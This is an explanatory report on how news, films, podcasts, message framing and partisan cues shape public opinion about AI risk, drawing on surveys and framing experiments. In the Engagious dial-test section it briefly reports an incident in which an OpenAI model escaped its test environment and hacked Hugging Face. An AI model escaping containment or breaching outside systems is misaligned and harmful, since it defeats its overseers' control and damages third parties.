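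Navigator also compared active news consumers, who roughly speaking seek out news, with passive ones, who take in what reaches them. Among active consumers, 71 per cent were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60 per cent of passive ones. The simplest explanation is that people who follow the news hear more stories of every kind. Worried people may also pay more attention to the news, or remember its alarming parts better. The 11-point difference therefore doesn't show whether negative coverage worries people.

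### Why a listener's opinions are weak evidence

Suppose a survey finds that 66 per cent of listeners to a podcast that attacks technology companies are worried about AI, compared with 38 per cent of non-listeners. The whole gap could come from selective exposure, in which people who are already worried choose to listen, rather than from the podcast alarming its audience.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 300 already distrust technology companies. Of those 300, 80 per cent worry about AI, compared with 30 per cent of the other 700. A podcast about AI risk has no effect on anyone, but it appeals mainly to the distrustful, so 180 of them listen and only 70 of the others do.

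| Group | People | Worried about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful listeners | 180 | 144 |
| Other listeners | 70 | 21 |
| Distrustful non-listeners | 120 | 96 |
| Other non-listeners | 630 | 189 |

So 165 of the 250 listeners are worried (66 per cent), compared with 285 of the 750 non-listeners (38 per cent). The gap is 28 points, even though the show changed nobody's mind. A researcher who had measured distrust could compare distrustful listeners with distrustful non-listeners and would find no gap. In practice, listeners differ from non-listeners in many ways, and a survey won't have measured all of them.

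People vary in how far they choose media that suit them. Political Wire's *Where Republicans and Democrats Get Their News* (2021) cites a Pew finding that 24 per cent of Republicans and 25 per cent of Democrats consistently relied on partisan "bubbles" for news. Coleman found that 52 per cent of people aged 50 and over who regularly get news from influencers gave shared opinions or values as a major reason for doing so, compared with 35 per cent of those under 50.

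In the same survey, 69 per cent of those who regularly get news from influencers said they mostly happened to see it, and the figure was 77 per cent among the under-30s. Selective exposure can still apply to these people, because platforms choose what to show them partly from what they have watched before. Someone whose feed fills up with videos about rogue AI may never have searched for one, but may have been shown them after watching a lot of videos about the evils of Silicon Valley.

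Researchers commonly use three methods to get closer to cause and effect. They can question people before and after they watch something, which removes fixed differences between people but not the influence of other news in between. They can compare viewers with non-viewers and adjust for known differences, as in the town above. Or they can randomly assign people to watch either the item or something else. Random assignment gives the most convincing evidence, but participants will sit through a programme they would have turned off at home.

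### Nuclear war and climate change on film

On 20 November 1983, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it. Campaigners against nuclear weapons hoped it would turn the public against President Ronald Reagan's arms policy, and many conservatives feared it would.

William Adams of George Washington University and his colleagues telephoned national samples just before and just after the broadcast, and found hardly any change in opinions about nuclear policy. Their samples represented the whole country, so it didn't matter that people had chosen whether to watch. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak looked more closely at viewers, and reported that after the film they were less hopeful about surviving a nuclear war and more inclined to do something to prevent one.

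These results are compatible. A viewer can learn that nuclear war would be worse than they expected and still disagree with their neighbours about how to avoid it. Someone who supported Reagan's new missiles could take the film as an argument for deterrence. Similarly, a film about AI might make both Sacks and Harris take extinction more seriously without resolving their disagreement about whether to race China.

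President Reagan watched the film at Camp David about six weeks before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. People sometimes credit the film, although he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and the treaty also needed a Soviet leader who would agree to it. A survey of the public would miss any effect the film had on Reagan, just as a survey of *All-In* listeners would miss any influence the show had on Trump.

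In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, climate change shuts down an ocean current and brings on an ice age within days. A few weeks after the film's release, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults, 139 of whom had seen it. Of the viewers, 83 per cent were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. The difference remained when he adjusted for political views and other characteristics, but people who choose to see a climate disaster film may differ from others in ways he did not measure.

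National opinion barely moved, because only about one adult in ten had seen the film. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by about 1 point.

In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers in Norwich before and after they saw the same film. Afterwards, viewers were more worried about climate change and other environmental dangers, such as radioactive waste, but thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events. They seem to have had trouble telling the film's science from its fiction, and to have discounted some of both. Many wanted to act but did not know what they could do, and focus groups a month later suggested that much of the worry had faded.

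That drop in belief is a problem for anyone who hopes drama will warn people about AI. A film in which a machine quickly destroys a city could make viewers more anxious about AI but less convinced by a researcher who describes a slower loss of control. Harris evidently expected this reaction, since he told Megyn Kelly's audience why his warning was not science fiction.

Documentaries ought to avoid this problem, because viewers expect them to be true. The best evidence comes from *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. Jessica Nolan surveyed cinema audiences before and after they watched it, and found that they were more knowledgeable, more concerned, and more willing to reduce their emissions afterwards. In a second study, she followed up with people a month later and found that the willingness they expressed right after the film did not necessarily lead to action.

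Grant Jacobsen studied purchases rather than questionnaire answers, using data on voluntary carbon offsets, payments meant to cancel out a household's emissions, in American postal districts. In the two months after the film's release, purchases within ten miles of a cinema that showed it rose by about 50 per cent relative to purchases elsewhere. He found little sign that the effect lasted a year. Cinemas may have chosen to show the film where people already cared about the climate, but that would not by itself explain the timing of the rise. So a documentary can change how some people spend their money, at least for a while. However, offsets were a cheap and obvious thing to buy, and a viewer alarmed by *The AI Doc* has no similar purchase to make.

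### Science fiction about machines

People have watched films about dangerous machines for decades, so these films have probably influenced how they think about AI. Research findings differ on the direction of that influence.

Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older Americans in 2016 and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Both findings are correlations, and the films may not explain them, since people who already like robots may watch more films about them. The studies also asked about different machines, and a viewer can like friendly robots while opposing armed ones.

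Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran a field experiment in which 75 people met a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a science fiction story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie, which shows that science fiction can calm people about a technology as well as frighten them. But the sample was small, and the story was a friendly introduction, so the experiment doesn't show what a story about a murderous robot would have done.

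Fiction may matter mainly to people who treat it as a guide to reality. In a survey of the American public, Karim Nader and colleagues found that people who thought films and television portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a surveillance tool. Films may have shaped these views, or people who already held them may have found the films realistic.

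Television drama can also change what people talk about without changing their views, an effect close to agenda-setting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, cites work by Petruzzelli and colleagues as evidence that the series *Black Mirror* influences public discussion of technology.

### News items and videos on AI extinction

The closest thing to a test of the coverage in this debate is a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants the public to know more about threats to humanity's survival. *AI X-Risk in the News* describes the April 2023 study of 350 American adults, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person saw one of seven items, with 50 people per item. The items came from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN, *Time* and Fox News, and included a *Time* essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky,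 who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

Before and after seeing the item, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century. They also estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10. By the Observatory's measure, awareness rose in 52 per cent of those who saw *The Economist*'s item, 48 per cent of those who saw CNBC's, CNN's or Yudkowsky's, and about 30 per cent of those who saw one of the two Fox items. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the item.

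Yudkowsky's *Time* essay raised the average estimate of extinction risk the most, by 11 percentage points. Another *Time* article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, was among the items that raised it least, by about 4 points. Barten directs the Observatory, which published this result even though it was unflattering to him.

The study had no control group of people who answered the same questions twice but saw something unrelated in between. Without one, it is hard to tell whether participants were persuaded. Someone who reads an article on AI and extinction, and then has to name possible causes of extinction, can guess what the researchers hope to hear and may answer "AI" to be polite. They might also write "AI" simply because it is fresh in their mind.

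Averages can also mislead in such a small group. After the Fox video, the mean estimate of extinction risk rose by about 8 points, but the median, the answer of the person in the middle, rose much less. If five people out of 50 each raised their estimate by 80 points and the other 45 didn't change theirs, the mean would rise by 8. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly concluded that a few people may have changed their estimates a great deal.

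The Observatory thought that trust explained why the Fox items did worse. More than 80 per cent of participants shown an item from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time* had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55 per cent for Fox's article and 62 per cent for its video. Trust may well matter, but the items also differed in argument, length and guests, and several of the more effective ones featured professors or well-known people. The difference between 48 and 30 per cent is also only nine people in a group of 50. To isolate trust, a researcher would have to show everyone the same item and vary only the outlet's logo.

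When the Existential Risk Observatory combined these results with those of an earlier round from December 2022, longer items tended to raise awareness more. The trend was weak for videos and had clear exceptions among the articles. One piece in *The Washington Post* was about as long as one in *Salon* but raised awareness much less. Length itself may therefore not be the cause, and a two-hour podcast may have no advantage over a shorter one. The study measured only short-term effects and included no podcasts, and the Observatory named both gaps as subjects for further work.

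The Observatory has since repeated its opening question, which records what people think before anyone shows them anything. Otto, in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, reports the share of participants who named AI, robots or computers among their three likeliest causes of extinction:

| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| Latest | 24% |

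The question doesn't mention AI, so nobody can be agreeing out of politeness. The rise is probably real, even if 24 per cent is imprecise. With 300 participants, the margin of error is about five points either way, and people who take surveys on Prolific probably use technology more than most. Otto also calls the method rough and admits that some participants did not take the questions seriously. The change can't be traced to any programme or podcast, because people also began to use chatbots themselves in those years. Otto's group hopes for a majority in favour of regulation aimed specifically at extinction, but Otto concludes that one is still unlikely.

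More recent work hasn't gone much further. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that brief, targeted educational material can make people more aware of catastrophic AI risks and more concerned about them, which agrees with the Observatory's results. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of *The AI Doc* or of any of Harris's interviews.

It would now be fairly easy to run a good test of how AI risk content affects people's views about AI. Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, recommends a podcast episode that the NPR journalist Ben Bradford made from her argument that AI threatens human existence, as part of a series about different ways the world might end. Researchers could randomly assign some people to the AI episode and others to an episode about another catastrophe, then question both groups that day and a month later. Both groups would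 have heard the same presenter describe a catastrophe, so any difference in their views about AI would come from what the AI episode said about it.

### After the September warnings

The coverage of September 2026 was far larger than anything in these studies, and opinion shifted briefly around that time. In Navigator Research's regular survey, 42 per cent of people viewed AI favourably in September and 51 per cent unfavourably. By early October the figures were 46 and 45 per cent. Among men aged 55 and over, net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) fell from plus 10 points in December 2025 to minus 10 in September, then rose to plus 12 in October. Among Republicans it fell from plus 17 to minus 1, then rose to plus 15.

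If the September dip was a reaction to bad news about AI, the reaction mostly faded within a month, much as worry faded after *The Day After Tomorrow*. But Trump may also have contributed to the recovery. He called the danger a hoax on 14 September, and later held a summit with AI executives and signed an order renaming the technology "Super Intelligence". Republicans' views recovered by 16 points, as one would expect if they were following him. Yet 59 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the order, so those events can't explain much of the change unless they had a large effect on the people who had heard about them.

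## Experiments that vary the message about AI risk

Reading about human extinction from AI makes people somewhat more worried about it and does not seem to make them less worried about the harms AI causes now. Messages about jobs and children are probably better at making people want to act, and they appeal to conservatives as well as liberals. The evidence on party differences is weaker because the best-controlled experiments did not compare Republicans with Democrats.

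### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, a computer randomly assigns each participant to read one of several messages or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the messages. Selective exposure can't explain it, as it could with podcast listeners, because participants didn't choose what to read.

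In these experiments, the outcome is the answer researchers compare, and the effect size is how much a message changes it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages on 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. A control group read neither text.

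The table gives two of the outcomes, both on a scale from −100 to +100, with the effect of each message in brackets. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted the effects for participants' characteristics, so the scores in the last two columns are approximate.

| Outcome | No message | Message on benefits | Message on costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | 29.0 (+20.5) | −20.9 (−29.4) |
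| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | 37.4 (−4.2) | 47.1 (+5.4) |

The message about AI's drawbacks changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. This is unsurprising, because people could almost answer the question about the environment by repeating what they had just read. Support for regulation also depends on what people think of government and companies, which one paragraph about electricity won't change. The effect of the benefits message on support for regulation was small enough to be due to chance.

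The negative message about AI's electricity use also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, but the positive message about buildings did not make them more optimistic. If real coverage has the same effect, repeated stories about data centres could make people more worried about AI in general. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that the messages differed in scope, since the negative one was about AI technologies such as ChatGPT and the positive one was about energy use in buildings. The positive message did raise support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, by 15.4 points.

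The experiment also varied the stated source of the information. Telling participants that it came from a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference. Neither source was tied to a party, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the same text came from Trump.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 64th percentile. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an effect of that size from a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against participants' views on a universal basic income. When researchers instead had chatbots slip such arguments into people's ordinary use for eight weeks, opinions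 hardly changed. Many of those people may have seen few of the arguments, just as most people see little of most news. An experiment measures how a message affects someone who is paying attention, so the effect is likely to be larger than that of the same message in a crowded feed.

### Whether extinction talk is a distraction

Some critics say warnings about extinction draw attention away from biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this argument into two claims. The first is that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment, and the second is that those effects distract people from today's harms. Either claim could be wrong. ChatGPT, rather than talk of extinction, may have caused the investment, and the rapid development that followed may have caused the fear. More investment also need not reduce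 attention to present harms, and might increase it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

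The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The effects would be negative if talk of extinction distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines |
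|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 |

The one negative effect in the table, −0.42, is the best evidence for the distraction claim, and it is not negligible. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, about three would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correcting for the number of tests, the −0.42 just missed the threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Only the first effect in the table clearly survived the correction, and it is positive.

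Worrying about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about other harms. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. These results count against the claim that warnings like Jacob Coxon's make the public forget about deepfakes.

The experiment is a weaker answer to people who say the same about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every harm as serious, but a Senate committee with time for one hearing has to choose, and so does an editor with one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the experiment leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

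### Which messages people prefer

Campaigners often use message tests, which ask people to react to several arguments to find the most popular one. These tests are weaker evidence than the experiments above because most have no control group, so they can't show whether a message changed anyone's mind. Their sponsors also usually want to win an argument.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and his colleagues describe a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and, rather than rating each one, had to choose the most and least compelling. They repeated this 15 times.

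Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, whichever wording Trippenbach's team used. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second-worst in most groups. The team believe that the danger of extinction is real and want the public to demand laws against it, so they are looking for whatever message will recruit people.

They think extinction messages fail partly because people push away reminders of death, and partly because nobody can relate a machine takeover to their own life. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strongest version of the first explanation, because the warnings made people more worried, which would not have happened if they had rejected them. The second explanation fits better, since a parent can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, and online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the press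 reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

The ranking has two limitations. It only compares messages with each other, so one can come last out of 18 and still persuade people. Also, in focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore need to include what the government could do before it leads anyone to call a senator.

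Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed preemption. They asked respondents whether they agreed with statements by well-known people, without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" in their work. Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against "the working man" and installs a rich elite. Thirty-two per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created and that developing it is a moral obligation, while 31 per cent disagreed.

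This doesn't show that moral or populist frames beat optimistic ones. The pope asked for so little that Andreessen could agree with him, whereas Andreessen's statement combined several large claims, and a reader who rejected any of them might reject the whole statement. When Sam Altman made a milder optimistic claim, about faster scientific progress, 38 per cent agreed and only 18 per cent disagreed. For David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies can win, 35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed.

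Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But the choice of quotations matters more here than the wording of the questions. The Institute for Family Studies' summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, lists the comparison of the pope and Hawley with Andreessen among its three highlights and leaves out Altman.

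### Conservatives and liberals

The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in late July and mid-August, just before the September warnings (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). It tested messages on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence.

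In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to them.

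If that is right, many conservatives would have doubted the executives' warnings in September even if Trump had never called them a hoax. It also suggests that the poor result for existential risk in October 2025 may be out of date, because Trippenbach's team had no incident like this one to describe. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which did much better. Two rounds of focus groups can't show how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story.

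Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moving on to Hugging Face, then catastrophe, and finally specific laws. It found that this order worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred particular measures, such as a "kill switch", to "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures but worried that companies would ignore them or that the government would enforce them badly. In the first round, people supported the proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction first.

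The memo gives no group sizes or scores and doesn't name a client. Engagious says it wanted to understand how people react to messages on AI risk. But it calls its script in favour of rapid progress the "opposition" script, so whoever paid for the tests presumably wanted guardrails. Engagious judged many of that script's arguments weak, though a firm working for the AI industry might have written a stronger script.

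There is some randomised evidence that protecting children appeals to both sides. Toscano and Stone showed each respondent one hypothetical candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Both Trump and Harris voters looked more favourably on candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were close to neutral on preemption. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, but random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair.

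Warnings about job losses carry more risk of dividing the parties. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They argue that the scope for making AI a partisan issue depends on whom people believe it helps and harms. A warning that AI will take jobs could appeal to everybody at first, but it could divide the parties if one blames billionaires and the other blames foreign engineers or China.

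Messages about national security appeal more to the right. Trippenbach's team found that warnings about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI from America's adversaries.

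The same poll suggests that a security label may reduce support among Democrats without increasing it among Republicans. In each party, 72 per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models. This comparison is only suggestive, because the policies differ slightly and the institute did not assign the wordings at random. The institute is also arguing for a position, as the title of its report shows. The mandatory standards that 78 per cent of voters chose over no regulation included preventing bioweapons, which few people would oppose.

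### The race with China

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 66 per cent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. Republicans, Democrats and swing voters were within two points of each other in their support for limits. Opponents of AI regulation most often warn that it would let China win. In the poll, the threat of China taking the lead reduced support for limits, but people who wanted rapid development were still a minority.

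A survey may understate how persuasive the China argument is. Listeners to *All-In* hear it every few weeks from hosts they like, which could sway them more than reading a single sentence in a questionnaire.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research used a single question to ask 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off between stricter AI rules and America's lead in AI. Most preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the firm had found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Because voters want both, a speaker can win support for either policy by mentioning only that one.

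Answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules on AI, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails, only 38 per cent did. A question that offers only regulation or defeat by China also leaves out other options, such as the US-China agreement that Tristan Harris wants. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men feared that America would restrict itself while China did not, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

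GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which describes an early experiment on arms-race messages, also concludes that communicators have to explain the policy trade-offs. People in China and the United States may also disagree less than the arms-race argument implies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Across the seven, people who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about it were more supportive of regulation, but trust in technology firms made no clear difference.

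### Whether any message backfires

None of these frames clearly backfired by pushing people away from the view it supported. The extinction headlines came closest. They seemed to make present harms look less serious in one study, but the effect did not appear in the next. The executives' warnings failed to convince conservatives in the first Engagious round, but the memo does not report that they made conservatives less worried about AI.

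But an average effect can hide opposite reactions in the two parties. If a message raised support for regulation by 10 points among Democrats and lowered it by 10 among Republicans, an experiment with equal numbers of each would find no average effect. Brodeur and colleagues did not ask participants about their party, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology but reported only combined results. So neither experiment can rule out that a warning that worries the average reader also makes some Republicans more hostile to AI rules. Both experiments also used texts that did not mention politicians.

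## Experiments that vary which party or politician sends the message

Republicans tend to support a policy more when they read that Donald Trump supports it and less when they read that he opposes it, even if his position is liberal. Researchers have found this pattern on issues such as the minimum wage and health care, but nobody seems to have published a controlled test of it on AI safety. The largest experiment on politicians and AI used a speaker with no party, and two of its three speeches made people slightly less willing to sign a petition about AI.

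### Shortcut or loyalty

A party cue experiment keeps the policy the same and changes who is said to support or oppose it. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 Republicans about a bill that would require safety tests for powerful AI models, and tells a randomly chosen half of them that Trump opposes it. If 70 per cent of those who aren't told this support the bill, compared with 55 per cent of those who are, the cue has lowered support by 15 percentage points.

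Political scientists have two main explanations for such effects. One is that people use cues as mental shortcuts when they lack detailed knowledge of a policy or the will to analyse it, as NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* puts it. A voter who usually agrees with Trump can save time by assuming that he is right about this bill too. The other is that people adopt their side's position out of loyalty to the group. Voters using a shortcut should rely on the cue less after learning what the bill does, while loyal voters should still follow the leader, even against the party's usual principles.

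Republican leaders mostly take conservative positions, so it is usually hard to tell whether voters who agree with them do so out of party loyalty or conviction. Trump had taken both sides on several issues, which helped researchers separate the two. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used his real statements in a survey of 1,300 Americans. One question, quoted in BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, said that Trump supported raising the minimum wage to over $10 an hour and asked whether the participant did too. Other participants read that he had taken the conservative position, and a control group read nothing about him.

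Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideology does. Conservatives who move left because Trump did are good evidence for that. But the result for people who knew little about politics also fits the shortcut explanation, since they have the most use for one.

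*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* repeated the experiment on 20 issues, including abortion, tariffs and background checks for gun buyers. The table, based on the article's online supplemental materials, shows how much each cue changed the liberal margin, the percentage taking the liberal position minus the percentage taking the conservative one.

| Group | Told that Trump took the liberal position | Told that Trump took the conservative position |
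|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +24 | −15 |
| Independents | +3 | −10 |
| Democrats | −2 | −1 |

Someone who changes sides counts twice in a margin, so the 24-point effect could mean that as few as 12 Republicans in 100 switched. Democrats' views barely changed, so there was no sign that they rejected a policy because Trump liked it.

People who cared least about an issue moved about 16 points after the liberal cue, compared with about 6 for those who cared most. The conservative cue produced no clear difference between these groups. AI is still a low priority for most voters, so Trump may have more influence over their views on it than on abortion or guns.

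The replication gave mixed evidence on whether people follow political cues as a shortcut or out of loyalty. People who knew more about politics were less influenced by the conservative cue, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but slightly more influenced by the liberal one. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort* found that facts weaken the influence of cues but thinking harder doesn't, which suggests that people use cues because they lack facts, not because they are lazy. Loyalty alone can't explain why the facts made a difference, so people probably follow cues for both reasons.

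Either explanation may apply less well outside America's two-party system. In *Experiments on Party Cue Effects*, Guntermann (2019) points out that most researchers have assumed, but not shown, that people follow the party they identify with. He thinks this explanation is unlikely in countries with many parties.

### What voters say they would pay

In October 2025, POLITICO and the polling company Public First (not the campaign group Public First Action) tried to estimate the dollar value of Trump's endorsement. They described two hypothetical tax laws to 2,051 American adults and varied only who supported or opposed them. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (8 November 2025), the typical MAGA voter would reject a tax cut that Trump and the Republicans opposed but would accept a tax rise that Trump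 endorsed.

Other Republicans had much less influence than Trump. The radio station WJBC reports that Republican voters would accept a tax rise of only $27 for a bill that Republican lawmakers backed without him. People who had voted for Kamala Harris would pay $61 a month more for a bill backed by Democrats, but would support one backed by Trump only if it cut their taxes by at least $33.

These sums are probably too high, because nobody had to pay them. A Trump supporter who accepts a hypothetical tax may only be expressing trust in the president. The bills also had nothing to do with AI. But the gap between Trump and other Republicans suggests that, in the party's dispute over AI, Senator Josh Hawley's support for AI rules would influence Republican voters much less than Trump's opposition.

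### A politician without a party

Battiston and colleagues ran their experiment between 10 October and 4 November 2024, when the parties had said little about AI. They surveyed 3,979 people in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. Many people already had worries that a politician could appeal to. In the control group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

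Three groups each read a different speech by an invented politician, and the control group read none. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages while "tech tycoons" took the benefits, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. The speeches did not mention extinction or loss of control. Participants could continue only after correctly answering questions about the speech.

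The experiment by Battiston and colleagues was closer to a framing experiment than to a party cue experiment, because the politician in it had no party. When asked whether the survey seemed politically slanted, 84 per cent of participants said no, and the rest were evenly split between those who thought it leaned left and those who thought it leaned right. The paper's title calls the treatment "politicizing AI", but a politician can talk about AI without making it a dispute between parties.

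Participants then gave their views on policy and could choose one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions matched the speeches, so one asked for policies to promote AI, another for protection for workers, and the balanced one for both. The table shows how each speech changed the results, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
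|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when arguing about intervention | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Willing to sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

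The pessimistic speech, the closest of the three to a warning about AI, had no statistically significant effect on people's willingness to sign any of the petitions. The paper's claim that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential" therefore holds only for the other two speeches.

Simple persuasion could explain the effect of the optimistic speech. If a politician convinces you that AI will create jobs, you have less reason to sign a petition against it. The effect of the balanced speech is harder to explain, because it made people more supportive of government action but less willing to petition for it. Perhaps hearing both sides left them unsure what to ask for. This fits the finding that the people who became less willing to sign were mainly those who had no clear view beforehand.

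About 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent (320 people) went to the website and signed one. Just over half of those 320 signed the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues could not match these signatures to the speeches, so the table shows effects on what people said they would do.

The drop in willingness to sign was clearest in the United States, at 5.1 points for both the optimistic and the balanced speech. In Germany the drops were 1.4 and 2.2 points, and in Italy 1.9 and 3.0, all small enough to be due to chance. The American and German results for the optimistic speech differ by 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 3, so that difference could also be due to chance, and we can't conclude that only Americans reacted. The countries differed more in how demand for intervention changed. The pessimistic speech raised it by 10.8 points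 in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany.

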